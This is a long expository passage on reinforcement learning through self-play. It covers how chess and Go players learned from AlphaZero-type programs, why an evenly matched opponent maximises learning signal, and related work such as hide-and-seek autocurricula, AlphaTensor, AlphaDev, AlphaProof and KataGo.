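Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, this pattern of rises and falls gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the result much less certain.

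The study also had no comparison group that did both rounds without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured how well the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, but not whether they would win more games.

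In the second round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. One concept involved giving up material and some king safety for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle on this concept but rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

Schut and colleagues suspect some of the difference between how AlphaZero and people play comes from their opponents. AlphaZero trained against an opponent with exactly its own knowledge, so it looks for the move that is best against correct replies. A person often prefers a slightly worse move that is easier to handle, or that gives a human opponent more chances to make a mistake.

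### What Go professionals took from the programs

Go offers a larger test of whether people can learn from these programs, because strong ones became freely available in 2017 and professionals began to study with them. In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. They also recorded when each game first differed from all earlier games in the collection.

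Professionals' moves improved markedly after the programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites the same group's finding that opening innovation increased remarkably between 2018 and 2021. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that new moves in this period also tended to be better.

The same review describes two studies that help identify the cause. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves had been fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. Shin's group also compared professionals who had access to the programs with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. The army players showed no significant improvement, which makes it hard to attribute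 the change to better coaching or general progress.

Using a program to grade people who study with programs is somewhat circular. A professional who memorizes the opening the program plays most often gets a high score, and the opening counts as new if nobody played it before 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games, in which the match between human moves and those of a program like AlphaGo Zero rose steeply from 2017. So the professionals learned something, but these measures can't distinguish understanding an idea from copying it.

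In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at a change in style instead. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when the fates of many groups and open areas depend on one another. To calculate it, they used KataGo, a leading open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's method, to predict who would end up owning each point on the board. They repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded where the predictions changed together.

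In professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period, tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise after 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a level higher than before. Today's professionals come close to Leela Zero, another program of the AlphaZero type, which has slightly higher tension. Better play alone does not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. (Beginners create a lot of it by crowding their stones into local fights.)

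The paper's title goes further than its data support. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that this was around the time of early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were still much weaker than professionals, and it is unclear what professionals would have learned from them. The later peak is more consistent with an influence from AI, but even for that peak the study has no group of players without access to AI, so it cannot make a comparison like the army one.

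### Superhuman play still contains mistakes

After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the remark as a sign of the limits of human creativity. The programs don't play perfectly either, and in some positions we can measure how far they are from perfect play.

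Chess endgames with up to seven pieces have exact solutions, stored in tables. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela Chess Zero against these tables, counting a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 visits per move, a strong network made no mistakes in any of the three-piece endings tested. It made a few with four pieces, for example 423 in 4.7 million positions where each side had a king and a pawn, or about one in 11,000.

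More search usually improved the choice of move, but a little search sometimes made it worse. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move. But the network overrated the position after a king move that only draws, so the search switched to that move. The program needed about 2,700 visits to return to the pawn move.

KataGo did worse on harder material. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) gave it 22 Go endgame problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller kept doubling the search, up to 102,400 visits, and the success rate rose at first and then fell.

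In one problem only a single move wins, and KataGo never settled on it. After 25,600 visits, nearly all of its search was going into a losing move. More search can't help much if the network rates winning and losing positions the same. These puzzles are unusually difficult. On easier positions, which the researchers made by playing some of the problems out perfectly, KataGo chose correctly 98% of the time. But a game requires many correct moves in a row, and when KataGo played from such positions against a perfect opponent, it kept the win 91% of the time.

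Husna and Müller think that KataGo looks for any winning move and has not learned the small differences in value between moves. That would fit the way these programs train against copies of themselves. A copy that misjudges the same half-point won't exploit the error, and half a point doesn't decide most games.

Where AlphaZero's choices differ from human tradition, they are usually better, but they can still be wrong, because a program can play better than people without playing perfectly.

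### A team of different AlphaZeros

People can solve some chess positions that AlphaZero fails to solve. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of puzzles that chess players had found or composed to confuse computers. One is named after a position by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which White seems lost but can draw by keeping the king on white squares. AlphaZero, trained with a smaller set-up than usual and given a million visits per position, solved about 4% of the Penrose set and 12% of the other.

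The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. It solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the other set. The method could therefore learn these positions, but two copies of AlphaZero playing from the usual starting position were unlikely to reach them. What it learned carried over much better to similar puzzles than to different ones. After training on part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the rest, but after training on a single Penrose position, it solved only 12% in a test on another.

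Next, Zahavy and colleagues tried to explore a wider range of positions without showing the system the puzzles in training. They trained a team of up to ten players that shared one network, with an extra input that identified the player. One player tried only to win. The others also earned a reward for keeping their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The reward shrank to zero once two players differed by a set amount, so they had no reason to play badly just to differ more.

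The players developed different habits. Some castled earlier than others, and one preferred a bishop on the long diagonal. When they searched as much as in training, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves in each of 3,233 standard openings. With longer searches of 100,000 visits, more of them chose the same move, and the average fell to 1.65.

The team solved more puzzles than a single AlphaZero that had played the same total number of training games, because some players found solutions that others missed. In ordinary chess, the team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Choosing a player for each position according to the search results increased the lead to 50 Elo points, which means an expected score of 57 out of 100 games. More elaborate ways of choosing which players met in training brought no substantial gain over ordinary self-play.

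## Why an equal opponent is a good teacher

The third premise of the argument is that AlphaZero improved because it competed against an equal opponent. People who defend this premise usually say that an evenly matched game is neither too easy nor too hard. More precisely, if a learner is told only whether it won or lost each game, it can learn the most from games it had an equal chance of winning or losing.

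### How much a learner can get from one result

Ignore draws, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let p be the learner's chance of winning. Its average result is then p. A win is 1 − p above that average and a loss is p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is ½, where it equals 0.25. It falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

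The variance matters because a reinforcement learner typically compares each result with the one it predicted, and makes its moves more or less likely according to the difference. A player that wins 99 of every 100 games already predicts a win, so its wins change almost nothing, and nearly everything it can learn about its mistakes has to come from the one loss.

Suppose the learner finds a change to its play that is worth 10 Elo points. The table shows how hard it is to notice that change from results alone, given how far ahead of its opponent the learner already is:

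| Rating gap | Chance of winning, p | p(1 − p) | Extra wins per 1,000 games | Games needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 14 | about 5,000 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 5 | about 15,000 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.5 | over 100,000 |

(The last column gives the number of games after which the extra wins are twice as large as the typical effect of luck.)

As the rating gap grows, chance causes less variation in the results, but the number of extra wins from a small improvement falls faster. The number of games needed to detect the improvement is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the learner's chance of winning. It is about 3 times as large at a gap of 400 points as between equals, and about 25 times as large at 800, whether the learner is ahead or behind.

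AlphaZero doesn't test its changes this way, but it still learns its value estimates from game results. If one side won nearly every game, the network could predict a win for that side in every position and almost always be right. Those predictions would give the search little basis for choosing between moves.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much language models can learn from rewards. The average adjustment for a given input can be no larger than a multiple of the reward's standard deviation raised to the power ⅔. So the model barely learns from an input when nearly all its answers earn the same reward, even if that reward is low.

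*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how fast a model learns under one common method, in which it attempts a problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the average. In an idealized version, the speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. At p = 0.91 the model would learn at about a fifth of its top speed, and at p = 0.99 at less than a hundredth.

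Other methods don't necessarily peak at exactly ½. Choosing tasks by p(1 − p) has been proven best for one classic algorithm, but *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) points out that the proof relies on strong assumptions.

### Why a copy keeps pace

If a program gains 100 Elo points a day while training against a fixed opponent that started as its equal, it will be 400 points ahead after four days and 800 ahead after eight. An up-to-date copy of the program would remain its equal because each improvement goes to both sides, so nobody has to measure the program's strength or look for a suitable opponent.

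The copy doesn't have to be fully up to date. Against yesterday's version, our imaginary program would have a 100-point lead and win about 64% of its games, for a variance of 0.23. Older copies are less useful. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the final versions of simulated fighters easily beat early copies, but won less often and drew more often against more recent ones.

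Even against an exact copy of itself, a program wins half its games only if the two sides alternate any advantage the rules give, such as moving first. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck. In games between the trained programs, whoever moved first won 63.4% of the time, and during training the learner always moved first.

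Ananda Kumar also tried to choose even matches. The learner's opponents came from a pool that included its own past copies, and a rule based on p(1 − p) favoured those it beat about half the time. At the end of the five training runs for which he reports win rates, the learner was still winning 66% to 82% of its games. Moving first explains part of this. The rest is because past copies and fixed opponents are mostly weaker than the current learner, and the rule can't pick an even match if the pool doesn't contain one.

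### How opponents create new problems

Even odds explain why a learner can get a lot out of each game, but not why there should always be something new to learn. Leibo and colleagues proposed the autocurriculum to explain that. In their example, a lone Go player has nothing left to learn after lining the edge of the board, but adding a second player changes which moves are good.

"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" defines a *challenge* as a change in how well a policy does relative to the alternatives. Suppose one player adopts a new strategy that changes the other's best response. The second player learns the new response, which may in turn spoil the first player's strategy. The sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum.

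Reinforcement learners normally face a trade-off between *exploitation*, doing what has worked best so far, and *exploration*, trying something else in case it is better. Leibo and colleagues describe "exploration by exploitation", in which the learner keeps doing what seems best but still reaches new situations because its opponent changes. When a strategy that used to win starts to lose, the learner changes its strategy without having set out to experiment.

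On their account, innovations appear when a challenge pushes a learner out of a *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. If the opponent never changed, the learner could stay there forever.

AlphaZero doesn't rely only on an equal opponent for new challenges. It also explores in the ordinary way, through deliberate randomness in its training games. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that competition will produce endless novelty, because the challenges can repeat in a cycle.

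### Six strategies in a game of hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). Its simulated world contained one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The players could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders scored +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite.

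Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there were no other rewards. In particular, nobody scored anything for touching a box or a ramp. The players went through six strategies:

| Games played so far (approximate) | Who changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both sides | Seekers chase and hiders run away. |
| 25 million | Hiders | They push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter. |
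| 100 million | Seekers | They drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. |
| 110 million | Hiders | They first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. |
| 380 million | Seekers | They bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. |
| Later | Hiders | They lock every box before building the shelter. |

Riding a box works because of a quirk in the simulation. Players can push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy, so the two that followed surprised them.

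Each strategy after the first solves a problem that the other side created, as the autocurriculum argument predicts. The experiment provides much less evidence about even odds. One network played both roles, so the sides were equally trained, but hiding and seeking are different tasks, and nothing kept each side's chance of winning at half. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

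Baker and colleagues also trained players without any competition, using rewards for curiosity. The simplest version counted the situations a player had been in and gave larger rewards for rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, players moved around a lot and pushed the boxes. When it covered everything a player could observe, they moved the boxes far less, because there were many other ways to reach a rare situation. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better. The researchers therefore had to decide in advance what was interesting to get interesting behaviour out of curiosity, which they did not have to do for the competing players.

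Baker and colleagues then gave the trained players five new tasks. On three of them, players trained at hide-and-seek learned faster and ended with higher scores than players trained on curiosity or starting from scratch, though the differences were small. They did slightly worse at counting hidden objects than those trained on curiosity. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than players starting from scratch, although they had already spent millions of games building shelters. The researchers suspect that the skills were too tied to the original game to reuse easily. These results fall well short of the general problem-solving ability that broader versions of the argument predict.

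### Comparing opponents directly

To test whether equal opponents teach better, researchers must change the opponent and nothing else about the training. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tried this with a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. He trained a program for 320,000 games in each of three ways: against copies of its current self, against a mixture that included past copies, and against a fixed set of rules called Smart. He then tested each version in 1,000 games against each of three types of opponent, where an even share of wins would be 25%.

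| Trained against | Wins against random players | Wins against Greedy (simple rules) | Wins against Smart (better rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The last column shows a surprising result: the program trained only against Smart was worse at beating Smart than the programs that had never played it. Patwa suggests that Smart always steers the game into the same sorts of position, so its opponent sees only a small part of the game. He thinks past copies are less useful because they make mistakes that the learner already knows how to exploit.

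These figures are tentative because each comes from a single training run, and luck in the test games alone could explain the 2.9-point difference between current and past copies against Smart. A bigger problem is that the program learned from the decisions made in all four seats when the current copy played every seat, but from only one seat when it trained against Smart. The current-copy program therefore had roughly four times as much to learn from in the same number of games.

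Patwa repeated the comparison with a different learning method. Training against the current copy again gave the best result, 32.5% against Smart, but this time training against past copies (28.8%) did slightly worse than training against Smart (29.9%).

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of opponents in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They had a small language model play six simple games, including Connect Four and Nim, against a random player, against itself, and against tree-search programs of increasing strength. Before training, the model won 57% of its games against the random player, about half against itself, and between 5% and 35% against the search programs. Training on the games against itself produced the strongest player, as measured against four test opponents.

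This fits the argument, but p(1 − p) can't explain all of it. The variance was almost the same against the random player (0.246) as in self-play (0.25), yet self-play worked better. Zhang and colleagues point instead to the moves in the training data. Self-play produced more moves, with a more even balance of good and bad. When they enlarged the data from the weakest search program to match, the trained model got worse. But they did this by repeating existing examples, so the test doesn't show what more games against that program would have done.

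Training against an equal opponent doesn't always give the best results. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), language models competed with one another at solving maths problems. They scored 0.875 when matched with the opponent closest in strength, 0.878 when moved gradually to harder opponents, and 0.861 when matched with the opponent furthest from them in strength. All three scores beat the 0.857 from training without competition, but the differences are small.

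AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used even matches only some of the time. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, its main players by default chose past opponents that were hard to beat. When they were struggling, they switched to a p(1 − p) rule, which favors even matches, because games against much stronger opponents can be a waste.

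### Matched difficulty and planned lessons

A schoolteacher who moves a class from addition to multiplication also manages difficulty, but does so by deciding the order of the lessons beforehand. With an equal opponent, the difficulty rises without a plan, and only because the learner has improved.

Programmers can plan a sequence of opponents in advance, match the learner with opponents near its own strength, or do both. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) did both with a program that learned a StarCraft-like game. In some training games, the program faced scripted opponents in five planned phases. In others, it faced past copies of itself and a strong existing program, with a p(1 − p) rule favouring those closest to it in strength.

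Planned lessons take work because somebody has to keep inventing new environments for the learner, which Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". But planned lessons can include positions that two equal copies would hardly ever reach, such as the puzzles from which Zahavy and colleagues started some of AlphaZero's training games.

Tasks can be matched to a learner's ability without an opponent. *No Regrets* (2024) describes a method that picks navigation tasks with a high p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, and so trains the learner on tasks that it solves about half the time. The tasks chosen by an older method had an average success rate of 85%, but their average p(1 − p) was only 0.01. It would have been about 0.13 if the learner had solved each task 85% of the time, so most of them must have been tasks that it nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

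An average success rate of 50% can mislead in the same way. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that a predicted rate of 50% may come from mixing up very easy questions with very hard ones.

### Equally weak players can stay weak

One objection is that two equally matched players can both be bad. In the earlier counter game, two copies that always take one from a pile of four give the second player a win every time. If they swap seats after each game, each copy wins half the games, so the variance is at its maximum of 0.25. If neither ever tries taking two, they will play like this forever.

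Two perfect players would also each win half their games, since the first player always wins and they take turns going first. So a 50% win rate doesn't show whether the players are beginners, experts or stuck. The variance of the results is only an upper limit on how much a player can learn from them, and coin tosses have the same variance of 0.25. To learn anything, the player has to vary its choices, and those choices have to affect who wins.

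For ordinary tasks, one remedy is to track changes in the success rate. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, a 2021 paper on the video game Minecraft, compares a learner's recent success rate on each task with its longer-term rate, and favours tasks where the two differ. This doesn't work when a player competes against a current copy of itself, because its success rate stays at half however much it improves. Researchers have to test the player against older copies or outside opponents to measure its progress.

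Patwa's card-game experiments show how much the rest of the training matters. All of the following players trained against their current copy:

| Learning method | Reward for varying its moves | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (adjusts the policy directly) | none | 37.1% |
| PPO | moderate | 43.5% |
| PPO | high | 39.7% |
| Q-learning (estimates the value of each move) | none | 27.3% |

Without the reward for variety, PPO became too predictable, often choosing its top-ranked move more than 90% of the time. It did no better against Smart than the player that had trained only against Smart but with the reward, and that player won 37.8% of its games. The Q-learning player had an equally matched opponent throughout, but won only slightly more than the even share of 25%.

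In hide-and-seek, progress also depended on the amount of training data and on the game's environment. OpenAI's players learned from 64,000 short stretches of play at a time. With 16,000 or fewer, they never learned to lock away the ramps. Without walls, the players reached only four of the six strategies, and only two when each side also had just one player. Baker and colleagues doubt that even the full game has a seventh strategy.

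## How much of the gain comes from competition

If AlphaZero owed its strength to competition, its method should work much worse without an opponent. DeepMind has tried the method on several tasks that have no opponent, including multiplying matrices, writing short sorting programs and proving theorems. In each task, something other than an opponent had to provide the problems and grade the answers.

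| Program | Source of problems | Source of grades |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Multiplication tasks of various sizes, plus random tasks with known solutions | The number of multiplications used |
| AlphaDev | The same sorting task, started afresh each game | Tests of correctness, plus the program's length or speed |
| AlphaProof | About 80 million mathematical statements | A proof checker, plus the number of steps in the proof |

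### AlphaZero's method without an opponent

AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. Rearranging a calculation can save multiplications. For example, a×c + a×d takes two, but a×(c + d) gives the same answer with one. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such savings into a one-player game. The position is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that represents the calculation left to do. On each move, the player picks one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the grid, trying to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

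It is hard to break a given grid into a few multiplications but easy to choose some multiplications at random and add them up into a grid, so the researchers used the easy direction to make practice problems with known answers. Training on these problems and the real tasks together worked substantially better than training on either alone.

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, which instead improves programs through a series of mutations, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A University of Lille catalogue lists a 2025 variant by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that doesn't need complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication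 Tensor* gives 48 as the current record outside binary arithmetic. For other sizes, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports improvements in 207 cases, found by making small changes to known methods and combining them.

AlphaDev plays a similar game, in which it builds a sorting program one processor instruction at a time. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues report in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that its program sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program. The human program found the smallest of A, B and C, even though an earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's program saved the instruction by comparing only A and B. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers, the first change to that code in over a decade.

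The AlphaDev team also replaced the learning and the tree search with random changes to a program, while still grading programs on correctness and length. Starting from nothing, this random search never found the best programs for sorting three, four or five numbers, even with at least as much computing power. When it started from a nearly optimal program that people had written, it matched AlphaDev on all three and needed less computation. A reliable grade was therefore enough to improve an existing program this way, but not to find a good one from scratch.

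AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that mathematics has no equivalent of the starting position in chess, from which self-play can reach every other position. They therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

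AlphaProof practised mostly on new problems and on those it solved only some of the time, and less on those it always or never solved. An equal opponent helps in a game in the same way, but here the researchers had to write a rule for choosing problems and keep a record of past attempts.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AI systems have since done better. AlphaProof's network had started by learning from a large body of code and mathematical text and from about 300,000 steps in human proofs.

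These three programs show that AlphaZero's method can make discoveries without a rival, but not that the rival was unimportant in chess. An algorithm that needs 47 multiplications can be ranked above one that needs 49 by counting, but chess has no such scale, so a program learns how good its moves are by playing them against an opponent.

All three programs also kept another of AlphaZero's advantages, the ability to work out the exact result of every move. Plaat and colleagues note that a program with exact rules can plan many steps ahead accurately, whereas one that has to learn the rules makes prediction errors that quickly accumulate.

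### Competing against one's own past results

Researchers have also added competition to a task that had none. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) trained an AlphaZero-style program to pack blocks into the smallest possible box. They made the blocks by cutting up a cube, so a perfect packing always existed. The plain reward was the cube's surface area divided by that of the program's box, which is 1 for a perfect packing and less otherwise.

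*Ranked reward* turns this score into a win or a loss. The program keeps its 250 most recent scores and uses, say, the 75th percentile as the score to beat. If that is 0.90, a packing that scores 0.92 earns +1 and one that scores 0.88 earns −1. A tie earns +1 or −1 at random, because otherwise the program could keep winning by repeating its usual score. A perfect packing always wins, even if it ties. As the program improves, the score it has to beat goes up.

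A threshold at the 50th percentile is like an equal opponent, and one at the 75th is like a stronger opponent that the program beats a quarter of the time. The table gives the average scores of the trained networks, playing without search:

| Reward during training | 3D, 10 blocks | 3D, 50 blocks | 2D, 10 blocks | 2D, 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| Ranked, 50th percentile | 0.902 | 0.838 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
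| Ranked, 75th percentile | 0.903 | 0.816 | 0.926 | 0.952 |
| Ranked, 90th percentile | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.950 | 0.958 |

Ranking helped a lot in three dimensions but little in two, where the plain reward already worked well. The even match was the best setting, or within 0.001 of it, in every column.

Competition may not explain the whole gain. Under the plain reward, packings that score 0.88 and 0.92 differ by only 0.04, but ranking can widen that difference to 2. Laterre and colleagues suspect that the program had trouble telling perfect packings from nearly perfect ones with the plain reward because the scores were so close. A fixed threshold would also have widened such differences, without making the program compete against its improving self. The researchers did not test one, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from competition.

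Ranked reward also has a weakness that two-player games avoid. In chess, both players face the same game, so the winner probably played better. A program competing with its past scores may lose only because the new blocks are harder to pack. Laterre and colleagues therefore recommend the basic method for sets of problems that are similarly difficult.

### Taking away the search

DeepMind measured how much AlphaGo Zero depended on search by having its trained network play without search. The network chose the move it gave the highest probability.

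| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 2,130 Elo points lower, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, even though both learned from the same self-play games.

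This test removed the search only after training, when the network had already learned from millions of moves chosen with search, so it doesn't measure how strong a program could become without ever searching. QZero, which trained without search, reached about AlphaGo's level, so self-play can produce a strong player without it.

Search and competition also overlap in a two-player game. Silver and colleagues point out that the tree search can be viewed as a form of self-play, since it chooses moves for both sides. But AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof all used tree search with no opposing side, so search can help without an opponent.

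### Better training from the same kind of competition

Another way to test the importance of competition is to hold it fixed and change something else. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero by training four network designs on the same collection of self-play games, then giving each the same search. A newer layer design added over 600 Elo points, and using one network for both policy and value, instead of two, added around another 600. None of this gain came from better opponents, because every network learned from the same games.

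KataGo, which also learns only by self-play, is a larger example. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors of the same type, using about one-fiftieth of the computation.

Wu then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in shorter training runs and estimated how much more computation each run needed to reach the same strength:

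| What Wu removed | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times as much |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Extra information about Go, such as which stones can be captured in a ladder | 1.55 times |
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
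| A better way of trying unusual moves | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these come to only about 9. Some of the remaining saving probably came from starting with small networks, which take less compute, and enlarging them later. Wu also found that several of the improvements mattered more as training went on, so two-day runs may understate their effect.

The first improvement helps because a win or loss contains so little information. If a player loses after misjudging one corner of the board, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a wrong prediction about who would own that corner does.

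Varying the length of the search helps because short searches leave time for more games, which provide more results for learning values. Learning moves requires longer searches, because a short one rarely improves on the network's first choice. KataGo used long searches on about a quarter of its moves and short searches on the rest, and trained only on the moves with long searches.

KataGo's efficiency also shows that superhuman Go did not require as much computing power as AlphaZero used. Computing power still mattered, but the amount a program needed depended heavily on the training method.

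### What people built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that AlphaZero had not really started from a blank slate. He listed what people had put in before the first game, including the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search and a network design that recognizes the same pattern anywhere on the board. He noted that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had been given neither rules nor search. In his view, AlphaGo showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

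The usual reply is that the same design worked for chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues contrasted this with earlier chess programs, which were so tuned to chess that adapting them to another problem took a lot of human work. If AlphaZero's success had depended on built-in knowledge of Go, it should have struggled at chess.

Later programs have weakened parts of Marcus's objection. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns to predict the results of its moves and uses those predictions in its search. It can play both board games and Atari games without being told the rules (*AlphaTensor* blog post, 2022). Marcus also doubted that such programs could switch to a board of a different size without retraining, but KataGo uses a single network trained on several board sizes and sets of rules.

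But the reply doesn't answer the objection about search, which people built into AlphaZero for all three games and into MuZero. Marcus accepted that AlphaZero's design might be enough for two-player games with no luck and no hidden information, but he expected other kinds of problem to need other built-in parts. The programs without opponents fit that prediction, since AlphaTensor needed a network designed for three-dimensional grids and AlphaProof needed a pretrained language model.

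### What each part contributes

In AlphaZero, the opponent provides positions to solve and a game result, the search finds better moves than the network's first guesses, and the network learns those moves for later games. We can't attribute a percentage of the gain to competition, because each part depends on the others. The search can't improve the moves for long without game results to correct its value estimates, and even a perfectly matched opponent does little to help a program that can't find better moves.

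In AlphaProof, the network stores what the search has found. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more search.

Self-play also leaves gaps. AlphaZero mostly failed to solve the chess puzzles until it started training games from them. In a post for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, Wu described a Go problem that many players consider the hardest ever composed, from a collection dating to 1713. Go programs trained by ordinary self-play, including KataGo, missed many of its key moves.

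Wu then trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of its games from positions in the problem. He did not give it the moves people thought best. For each position, he adjusted White's compensation points so that KataGo rated the game as roughly even. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found and suggested three new ones. It learned these moves by playing roughly even games against itself, but a person had to choose the starting positions first.

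## When one side becomes much stronger during training

AlphaZero's two sides stay equal because they share a network, so every improvement reaches both. Two learners that train separately may not stay equal. If one improves faster, it may begin to win nearly every game, and then neither side learns anything more from the results. This is called *disengagement*.

The weaker side loses whatever small change it makes to its play, so it can't tell which changes are better. The stronger side wins even when it plays carelessly, so nothing corrects its mistakes. (In the terms of the previous section, p(1 − p) is close to zero for both.) *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) describes the stronger side as an "unhittable target" and notes that both sides stop improving.

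A weak opponent can also limit what the stronger side learns. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) measured this in a game where an attacker designs units and sends them down a ten-lane board towards four defenders. When both sides learned, the attacker sent units down both edges of the board at once in 94% of games, and sent one unit directly behind another, so that the first could act as a shield, in 98%. An attacker trained against defenders who moved at random used these tactics in only 14% and 21% of games, but it still won, in 14 steps on average instead of 83.

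The attacker with helpless opponents used tactics less partly because its games were shorter. But it also used each tactic less than a quarter as often per step, because it didn't need them.

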